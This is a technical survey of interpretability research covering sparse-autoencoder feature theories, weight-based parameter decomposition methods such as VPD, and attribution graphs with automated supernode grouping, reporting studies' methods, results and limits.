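In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) accept that SAEs vary but argue that a network may still have one fixed set of features, which they call atoms. Each SAE would find only some of them.

**The postulate.** A model's representation of any text is a sum of a few directions from one very long list, and it is possible to work out from the sum which directions went into it. Formally, there is a matrix A, whose M columns are the atoms, and a function z that gives each atom a strength of zero or more, with at most K of them above zero for any input x. They satisfy

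f(x) = A z(x) for every input x
‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

where f(x) is the representation and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The second line makes decoding possible. If two lists of strengths gave the same representation, their difference v would have at most 2K nonzero entries and Av would be zero. Then v must be zero too, so the lists are identical.

**The uniqueness theorem.** If such a list of atoms exists, no other dictionary describes the representations as efficiently. Suppose another decodable dictionary has m features, uses at most k at a time and reproduces f exactly. If (m = M and k = K), or k < K, or (m < M and k < 2K), then it is the atomic dictionary with its features in a different order. So no such dictionary uses fewer than K features at a time, and one with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K.

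The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, with strengths that vary freely enough that the inputs don't all lie in a few lower-dimensional slices. This condition is demanding, and it explains why the coloured shapes don't contradict the theorem. A single "blue square" direction covers every case if blue and square always have the same strengths, but it couldn't reproduce the inputs if their strengths varied separately. So whether large SAEs should find atoms or combinations depends partly on how freely the strengths vary in real networks.

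**The recovery principle.** An SAE too small to hold all the atoms finds the most common ones, and a larger SAE finds those and more. As in the quanta hypothesis, extra capacity takes you further down the same list. Formally, let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m features and the right sparsity, whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers atom i whenever

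pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. An SAE recovers an atom if one of its features has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The principle assumes, among other things, that no atom always accompanies another.

The guarantee is weak. If the share of inputs that use the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as √m, so making the dictionary four times as large only doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than guaranteed.

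A further theorem covers hierarchies, such as "pet" with "dog" and "cat" below it. Given enough features, an SAE should have one that is active whenever "pet" is, and one for each animal. Peng and colleagues explain splitting as a stage on the way there:

1. With one feature available for this family, the SAE learns a general "pet" feature.
2. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears.
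3. With three, the general feature returns alongside one for each animal.

They call the mixtures molecules.

### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on representations of 90 million texts, allowing 32 active features in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest.

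The first prediction is that many features persist as dictionaries grow. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching features by when they were active instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

They also predicted that SAEs trained on different data would share features. Across five collections of text, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 features shared 26–59% of their directions. For directions from principal component analysis, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. The theory doesn't predict a particular percentage, so 26% is compatible with it, although most features are unshared at that level.

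The last test looked for parent and child features in three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, geography and biological species. On average, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered every level best. For the letter "a", the general feature faded and then returned, as the theory predicts. The table gives the share of inputs on which it was active for three two-letter beginnings:

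| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from forcing an SAE to use too few features at once. This could explain much of their disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose dictionaries grew 128-fold while the number of active features stayed around 40. Their conclusion also fits the finding that absorption is worse in sparser SAEs.

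But Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features reduced the overlap between seeds, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the unstable share rose from 5.3% with 32 active features to 11.8% with 80. If looser sparsity simply revealed the true atoms, we would expect different runs to agree more.

### Would the theory hold for generative models?

An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, mainly so that software can compare texts. A generative model produces a vector for every token at every layer, and those vectors must contain the information later layers need to predict the next word. The tests therefore don't show how well the theory describes a chatbot's residual stream, and Peng and colleagues name studying it as a natural next step.

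Gerasimov and colleagues' results partly support it. They found a large group of stable features in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2. In GPT-2, the stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, as the recovery principle would suggest. However, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after the SAEs had trained on 10 billion tokens.

If the unstable features are like the 20 features in a plane, the postulate fails for them. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so some combination of them adds up to zero, which the second line of the postulate rules out when K is 2 or more. The real unstable features spread over many more dimensions, so whether the postulate fails for them still has to be tested.

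Peng and colleagues assume linear features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training should produce them. In their model, a few hidden variables z determine the probability of each label, and a network learns to predict the label. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of these variables that matter for the labels. If the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, the best possible encoder is linear in the variables, apart from a part that the output step ignores. If it has fewer, the best encoder is generally nonlinear.

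A linear encoder may still mix the variables. To recover them individually, Zhou and Klindt add two assumptions for networks like this. At most k variables are active at a time, and no nonzero combination of 2k or fewer variables becomes zero when the world compresses the variables into the n′ quantities that matter. This is nearly the same as the second line of the postulate. Under these assumptions, an ideal sparse decoder can recover every variable from the mixture, even when variables far outnumber dimensions.

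Predicting the next token is a labelling task with a linear output step, so the theory may apply to a language model's last layer. It doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. The theory also assumes perfect training, and nobody knows whether n′ for ordinary text is smaller than a model's number of dimensions.

Zhou and Klindt's simulations show that features can exist without dictionary learning fully recovering them. A sparse decoder trained with the true variables as a guide recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without that guide, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did worse when more were. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their theory is whether true sparse variables exist in the world.

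### Features and the words people have

Many features correspond to concepts that already have names. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 features that were active on similar inputs in the two embedding models, including "trade tariffs and protectionism" and "trigonometric half-angle identities". Their largest Gemini SAE also contained familiar hierarchies, such as one from food to potatoes to hash browns.

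Features that recur across seeds (stable features) seem to fit human concepts better than those that don't (unstable features). Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe GPT-2's features. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of the descriptions of stable features and 4.1% of those of unstable ones. "Substring", which usually means a fragment of a word, appeared in 11.3% of the stable descriptions and 38.9% of the unstable ones.

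A feature's name can be less accurate than it seems, because researchers tend to name features after the inputs that activate them most strongly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted on a forum, points out that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

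Other features combine human categories in ways that seem accidental. One in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films, which few people would group together except by spelling. The largest SAE had separate features for these, which suggests that the small one merged them because it had too few features to represent each one.

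The indirect object identification (IOI) task allows a direct comparison between learned features and human categories. Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the name that is the correct answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They built a dictionary by hand, averaging the activations for each value of each attribute. Three of its features were enough to approximate an activation well, and swapping one feature for another changed the model's answer as intended more than 80% of the time.

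SAE features were less useful for control. Features from SAEs trained on IOI prompts required more changes and succeeded less often, and features from SAEs trained on ordinary text often required 32 or more changes. Many of the features were interpretable, but they corresponded to combinations of the attributes, such as one name in one position or any of a group of names.

Makelov and colleagues also found distortions in the features the SAEs learned. In head 10.0, a name mover, both names affected the answer about equally, but the SAEs learned clear features for the right answers and few for the repeated names. The signal for the right answers was slightly larger, and when they shrank it, more features for the repeated names appeared. The SAEs also tended to split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into many features with no clear meaning.

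So on this task, human categories gave better control than learned ones. But Makelov and colleagues chose their attributes from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already traced, and they report that this choice was crucial. Their categories worked well partly because earlier research had shown which distinctions GPT-2 small makes.

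## Units found in the network's weights

Sparse autoencoders find features in a network's activations, not in the weights that compute them. A researcher who finds a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge still doesn't know which weights produced it or which later weights respond to it. Transcoders come closer to describing the computation. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. But it is usually much wider than the layer, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that it may perform computations the layer could not. An explanation of the transcoder may therefore not explain the original model, and it gives little guidance on which of the model's weights to edit.

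Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces. Any combination of the pieces is still a set of weights for the same architecture, so researchers don't have to guess in advance what form the computation takes. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, compares activations to a model's "thoughts" and weights to its code.

### From whole copies of the network to rank-one pieces

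*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It divides a network's weights into components that add up to the original, and runs each input on only the few components with the highest attributions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, researchers must guess how many components an input uses, and gradient-based attributions are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

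Their stochastic version (SPD) splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, trains a function to predict which ones an input needs, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the rest. It recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some where APD worked poorly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit in a tiny model trained to do induction.

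A related method decomposes gradients instead of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, measure how far the network's output on each sample diverges from a reference output and take the gradient of that divergence with respect to the weights. They look for low-rank directions in parameter space such that a few of them add up to each sample's gradient. Quanta Discovery from Gradients also compares gradients, but it puts each token in one group, while this method lets a sample use several directions. The method recovered the subnetworks in toy models almost perfectly.

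### How VPD splits the weights

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ, summed over subcomponents c

Each subcomponent has a read direction, V, and a write direction, U. Given an activation x, it outputs U multiplied by the number V · x. If V = (1, 0), U = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), then V · x is 3 and the output is (0, 6). The subcomponents and a remainder, Δ, add up exactly to the weight matrix, and training keeps Δ small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

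The decomposition has to meet four requirements:

1. The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. Removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output intact.
4. Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

To decide which subcomponents a token needs, a second network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

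m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, since m is then 1 whatever r is. One with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network together, so that the model's output changes little for any r while the importances stay low.

Even a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to perform one computation when V · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent needed on half of all tokens than the total for two that are each needed on a quarter.

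The second network's published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, compared with 67 million in the model under study. The ablations test its outputs, so researchers don't have to take them on trust.

### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

Removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once is too weak a test. Suppose one component adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unneeded, but removing only the second raises the score by 5.

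Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition that would pass the weak test but explain nothing. It has a separate component for every training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input and is marked as needed only there. One more component supplies whatever is missing from the sum. Each input then needs only one component, but the set is just a lookup table. The decomposition fails when unneeded components are allowed to stay on, because those made for other inputs change the output.

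Checking every combination is impossible, so SPD tried random ones. Random choices can miss the worst cases, and when the researchers trained without an adversary, they could find values of r that made the output worse than random. VPD therefore also uses an adversary, an optimiser that changes r step by step to make the output as bad as possible.

A test with an unlimited adversary would be too strict. In superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. If 50 of them each add 0.1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.1, they cancel out. An adversary that removes only the second 50 raises the score by 5, although the input uses none of these circuits. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same r for a whole batch of inputs, so that it tends to find faults that affect many of them. They say they don't know how much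 robustness is enough.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a broad collection of text and decomposed its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 ended up in use, and 205 were needed for a typical token. The table compares versions of the model by their loss and by the fraction of the original training run needed to reach that loss.

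| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary did more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter, so the third requirement holds only approximately.

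To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several examples on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, and better than transcoders that, like VPD, were trained on the model's final output.

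VPD showed much less feature splitting than the transcoders. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether the researchers allowed half as many as in the main run or four times as many, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. When the transcoder dictionary was enlarged from 4,000 to 32,000 features per layer, 57.0% of the smaller transcoder's features had more than one match in the larger. The figure for VPD was 2.7% after the same eightfold increase in capacity. The third requirement should produce this result, because several narrow copies of one mechanism would interfere with one another if they could all be on at once.

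### Attention computations spread over several heads

Most circuit studies treat an attention head as one part, but VPD's subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer. Before softmax, the score that makes one token attend to another is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query weights and one from the key weights:

score = Σ (x · V_q) (U_q · R U_k) (y · V_k)

Here x and y are the activations at the attending and attended tokens, and R depends on the distance between the two tokens. U_q and U_k are the parts of the write directions that belong to this head.

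In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so a conventional study would label it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Both are needed on over 96% of tokens, and both also affect other heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer made no noticeable difference. So in this model, a single head is not the natural unit for describing the behaviour.

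Another group of subcomponents closely, but not exactly, matches a category from grammar, the dummy subject. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" works with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Together they make the verb attend to "there" in phrases such as "there is a problem". But they also respond to "it is mine", where "it" refers to a real thing, and they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

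### A pronoun and a closing bracket

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set that preserved it. Without an adversary, the search returned six subcomponents, which form two routes. Four carry information associated with women from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. Removing the last of these four from the full model made "his" the top prediction. The other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

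This explanation is mostly incomplete. Run alone, the six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does, but an adversary that can vary the other subcomponents lowers it below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress routes to other words. When the search included an adversary, it kept 150 subcomponents, but an attack still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443. The researchers believe the same problem affects much of the published work on subnetworks. The simpler of the two circuits that Wang and colleagues tested for indirect object identification (IOI) had the same weakness.

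For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the search with an adversary kept 160 subcomponents. Of these, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the "princess" graph, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44 for prompts that differ by one word. The small "prince" circuit predicts "his" even when it runs on the "princess" prompt, which suggests that the male pronoun is the default and information about "princess" overrides it.

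The second case is closing a bracket. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547, and the adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents. Information about the opening bracket moves to "v" mostly through attention in the second and third layers. The two layers work partly in series, because the information the second layer moves helps trigger the third layer's search for an opening bracket. Removing the third layer's attention output at "v" cut the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The third layer therefore seems to supply the type of bracket, since the model still predicts a closing bracket without it.

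Most of the 158 subcomponents appear to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks, so here a human task matches a substantial group of the model's own parts. But the graphs show only how strongly one subcomponent influences another on one prompt. Nobody could calculate the model's output from them, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet explained the computation.

### Editing the weights by hand

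If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o". The edited model tended to predict a surprised face, ":o", wherever an emoticon began.

The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRAs trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. LoRAs trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons. The edit shows that the label was accurate enough to act on, but not that such edits are generally better than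 fine-tuning.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made a more demanding edit to a 12-layer model. They decomposed only the parts needed to complete two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents. The model then completed each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The training had not optimised for such swaps, and the researchers tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the result from many attempts.

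This targeted method is partly top-down because people choose the inputs, but they don't supply a measure of success or an account of the task. Applied to CSS, the language that styles web pages, it found 1,638 subcomponents in the four-layer model using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, though a person would probably have put both in one category.

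### What remains unsettled

The most obvious limit is model size. The four-layer model is tiny, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report that VPD does badly on larger ones. On one weight matrix of Gemma 2 2B, VPD's components scored 0.20 on the odd-one-out test, no better than guessing, while their own method's components scored 0.62. Their method ties each weight component to a feature learned from activations and trains it to reproduce the output of its own matrix instead of the model's final output. It worked on a matrix in a model with 8 billion parameters, and in the IOI circuit it recovered components with known roles, such as detecting a repeated name. But they left out VPD's requirement about removing unneeded parts, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. Their components may therefore be easier to interpret without meeting the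 condition that makes VPD's explanations trustworthy.

Each subcomponent also belongs to only one matrix, so researchers must group those that work together to find whole mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues merge groups when doing so shortens a description of which groups each token uses and how large those groups are. A setting called α controls how much group size adds to the description's length. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, their formula merges two equally common subcomponents if each is needed on more than about 60% of the tokens that need the other. At α = 60, the threshold is about 90%. The researchers didn't tune α carefully. Their method also groups only parts needed at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms such as induction, whose parts act at different positions. They mostly interpreted single subcomponents rather than groups.

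Another difficulty is that VPD favours short descriptions of the weights needed for a given input, whereas researchers want a short description of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues call the first a proxy for the second and say that no principled measure of a subcomponent's simplicity exists yet.

Bushnaq and colleagues also remark in a footnote that one must first accept, as a matter of philosophy, that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. Their repeated runs give some reason for doubt. When they changed only the random seed, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, against 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81. The number of subcomponents in use is therefore much more stable than their identity. The researchers suggest that a network may have a range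 of equally faithful sets of mechanisms rather than one correct set. Two teams could then group the same model's weights differently and both pass every test.

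## Attribution graphs on arbitrary prompts and the patterns that recur

A list of a model's features or weight subcomponents doesn't explain how it reached a particular answer. An attribution graph shows which of these units the model used on a single prompt and how they affected one another. Most researchers build the graphs from transcoder features, though Bushnaq and colleagues built them from weight subcomponents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer language model. The method needs no dataset, corrupted prompt or human account of the task, so researchers can use it on any text. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open-source version and reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

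### Building the graph

A transcoder's prediction of an MLP layer's output has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b, summed over features i

The transcoder computes fᵢ, the strength of feature i, from the layer's input x. The vector dᵢ is the direction the feature writes, and b is a constant. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

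Building a graph then takes six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, their strengths and all the attention weights.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder. Add back the difference between the real output and the transcoder's as an "error node", so that the replacement model gives exactly the same answer on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention weights at their recorded values. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is now addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.
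4. Compute the direct influence of every token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the scores of the likeliest next tokens.
5. Prune the nodes that have little influence on the output.
6. Group the remaining features into supernodes by the role they seem to play.

Because of the freezing in step 3, the influence in step 4 has a simple form:

influence(s → t) = f(s) × [P d(s)] · e(t)

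Here f(s) is the strength of the earlier feature s, d(s) is the direction it writes, e(t) is the direction the later feature t reads, and P is the fixed map that carries information from s to t. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 5 at the word "Dallas", and an attention head at the end of the prompt gives that word 40% of its attention. If, at full attention, one unit of the feature would add 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, the influence through this head is 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

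In step 5, the software ranks nodes by their total influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes, and keeps the top ones until their shares add up to a threshold. If the largest shares are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.4 keeps three nodes. Pruning matters because the graphs are big. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a typical graph for a short factual prompt in the small model Gemma 2 2B has 600 to 5,000 features.

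### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, and neither does the answer, so a group of Texas features that influences the answer is a sign that the model takes an intermediate step too. Researchers have found such groups in a Claude Haiku model, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A simplified graph has two routes:

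Dallas → Texas → say Austin
capital → say a capital → say Austin

Ablations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fit this picture. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the intact model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Oklahoma City is the capital of a neighbouring state, so the model still seemed to be selecting a capital, but with less certainty about the state. Ablating a group linked to capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

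The supernodes in an attribution graph can leave out much of the computation. Birardi and Paulo's graph for Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features after pruning, and their software grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. Only 53% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passed through these supernodes. A hand-annotated version grouped 21 features into five supernodes, which carried 30%. The automatic version covers more of the influence but uses about 22 times as many features.

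### Three ways to automate the grouping

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Several teams have tried to automate annotation, and they differ in what they count as evidence that two features play the same role.

**Effects on the prompt at hand.** ADAG works with the model's own MLP neurons, without a transcoder. For each neuron, it computes how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. It then compares two neurons on both counts, using cosine similarities a and c, and combines them as

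similarity = 2ac / (a + c), with negative values of a or c set to zero

Two neurons that respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but push towards different answers (c = 0.1) get a combined score of 0.18, whereas a plain average would give them 0.5. ADAG averages this score over all the prompts where both neurons matter, then applies spectral clustering.

Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for the capital-city prompts. These clusters scored 0.19 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so their boundaries are fairly blurred. Language models then labelled the clusters. To test the labelling, the researchers used eight groups that people had chosen earlier for the Dallas prompt, and scored each label by how well another model could predict the group's behaviour from it. The models' labels scored about the same as an expert's for describing what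 activates a group (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for describing its effect on the answer (0.81 against 0.65), but the models' scores were the best of 20 attempts for each group.

**Behaviour on related prompts.** Birardi and Paulo have a language model write four or five short "probe prompts" on the same subject, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and record where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles. The rules named one feature in layer 20 "Say (capital)" because it peaked on "is", "as" and "the" across the probes, each time shortly before "capital". The Dallas prompt alone, where it was most active on "is", would have suggested a feature for that word. The other three roles are detecting one particular word, detecting a family of related words, and responding diffusely to a relation or context.

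The supernode names were tested by swapping states. In a prompt about a city in another state, that state's supernodes were ablated and the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin were amplified, to see whether the answer changed to "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states, and for 38 when the Texas supernodes came from the human annotation. It worked for 6 when the most influential features were amplified regardless of label, and for none with random features. Across swaps between all pairs of states, the success rate was 72.8%. It was 77.8% for book characters and their authors, 41.7% for products and company founders, and 18.9% for paintings and painters, always well above the controls.

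The swaps are good evidence that the labels are meaningful, but weaker evidence for the two-step route. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of city, state and answer supernodes worked. Some of these combinations include features that promote "Austin" directly, and amplifying those features could produce the right answer in a model that never represented the state.

Patel and colleagues use the simplest method, which groups features by their descriptions in words. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five examples of text that activate it and from the tokens it promotes. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. It receives no information about the layers, the word positions or the links between features.

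The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model was given the description of a supernode and ten features, and asked to pick the feature that belonged. It was right 93.4% of the time for automatic groups and 66.6% for human ones. With only the 50 most influential features, which makes the automatic groups about as large as the human ones, their score was 80.8%. On a second test, which used samples of text, automatic and human groups scored about the same.

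Supernodes can be coherent and score well without showing how the model gets its answer, as happened with arithmetic. Earlier work had found that models add numbers by two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions and obtained 1,885 supernodes, of which only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others named digits and symbols in the prompt or were versions of "say a number". Yet in a sample of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on the first test.

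### The intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts

Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. Their method found a supernode for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the method hadn't grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Switching the supernode off lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling its strength raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

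This is the best count reported here of one pattern across many graphs, but it has no control. "Dallas" probably activates Texas features in many sentences that don't require the state. If a Texas supernode also appeared for "Dallas is famous for its", its presence in the capital prompts would partly reflect a habitual association. The labelling model also receives the prompt and the top predictions. Its instructions are to take names only from the feature descriptions, but it has enough geographical information to infer which group the researchers want.

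The result also depends on which units make up the graph. Patel and colleagues' method placed 60.2% of transcoder features in supernodes, but only 21.6% of the model's own neurons. For a prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode that the neuron graph lacked.

### What it takes to call a pattern a motif

A motif is a pattern of connected roles that recurs across the graphs of many prompts. The Dallas and Burlington graphs share no state features, so any motif they have in common must lie in how the roles are connected.

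Finding patterns that recur across graphs requires a definition of each role that doesn't mention the content of the prompt. For example, a role could be "a supernode for something named in neither the prompt nor the answer, which receives influence from a word in the prompt and passes influence to the answer." Two people could apply this definition to a new graph and compare their decisions. "Texas features" would not work as a role because it refers to the content of the prompt.

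Claims that a pattern recurs across attribution graphs also need a count of how often it appears on prompts that the researcher did not choose for showing it. Ten graphs that all show the pattern are weak evidence that it is common if the researcher drew many more and left out those that don't show it.

The third requirement is a baseline for chance, since simple patterns often appear by chance in dense graphs. Suppose a graph has two supernodes for words in the prompt, three in the middle and one for the answer, and each possible link between neighbouring levels exists with probability 0.5. A given middle supernode then connects the prompt to the answer with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and at least one of the three does so in 1 − 0.625³, or 76%, of such random graphs. Finding a chain from prompt to answer in three quarters of graphs would therefore be no more than chance predicts. A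 fair baseline would shuffle the links or the labels in real graphs and count the patterns again.

None of the patterns reported so far meets all three requirements:

| Pattern | Example | Count | Baseline for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step recall | Dallas, Texas, Austin | 97 of 100 prompts written to need it | None |
| Parallel candidate answers | Several film-award categories active at once | None, examples only | None |
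| Planning ahead | River features before "Fork" | None, examples only | None |
| Features that prepare an output | "Say a capital" just before the answer | 29% of supernodes in addition graphs | None |

Features that prepare an output have the most clearly defined role, because Birardi and Paulo's rules require them to be most active on function words such as "is" or "the" and to sit in layer 7 or later. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) also found support for this role in a different kind of study, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They gave the model Gemma 1 2B lists of examples such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and found what they call task-execution features. On average, 89.8% of these features' activation fell on the arrow, just before the model had to answer. If activation were spread evenly over the four parts of each pair (input,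 arrow, output and line break), about 25% would fall there.

The 89.8% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers found the features by breaking down an average of the model's activations at the arrows. The features' behaviour on ordinary text is more convincing. For example, the feature for opposites is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears. When the researchers added the features to a prompt without examples, most improved predictions on only one task, except in families of related tasks such as translation into English. So the role seems general, while the features that fill it mostly belong to one task or a few related ones.

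### Searching 1,000 Wikipedia prompts

All of these patterns came from prompts that somebody chose for a reason. Patel and colleagues also tried the opposite, which is to draw graphs for ordinary text and look for anything interesting. They cut 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia off in mid-sentence, annotated the graph for each, and had a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, rate every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

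- a hidden intermediate concept or several steps of reasoning
- parallel or competing computations
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person wouldn't expect
- any other notable structure

The ratings cut 1,000 graphs to 10. The researchers read those and found two interesting.

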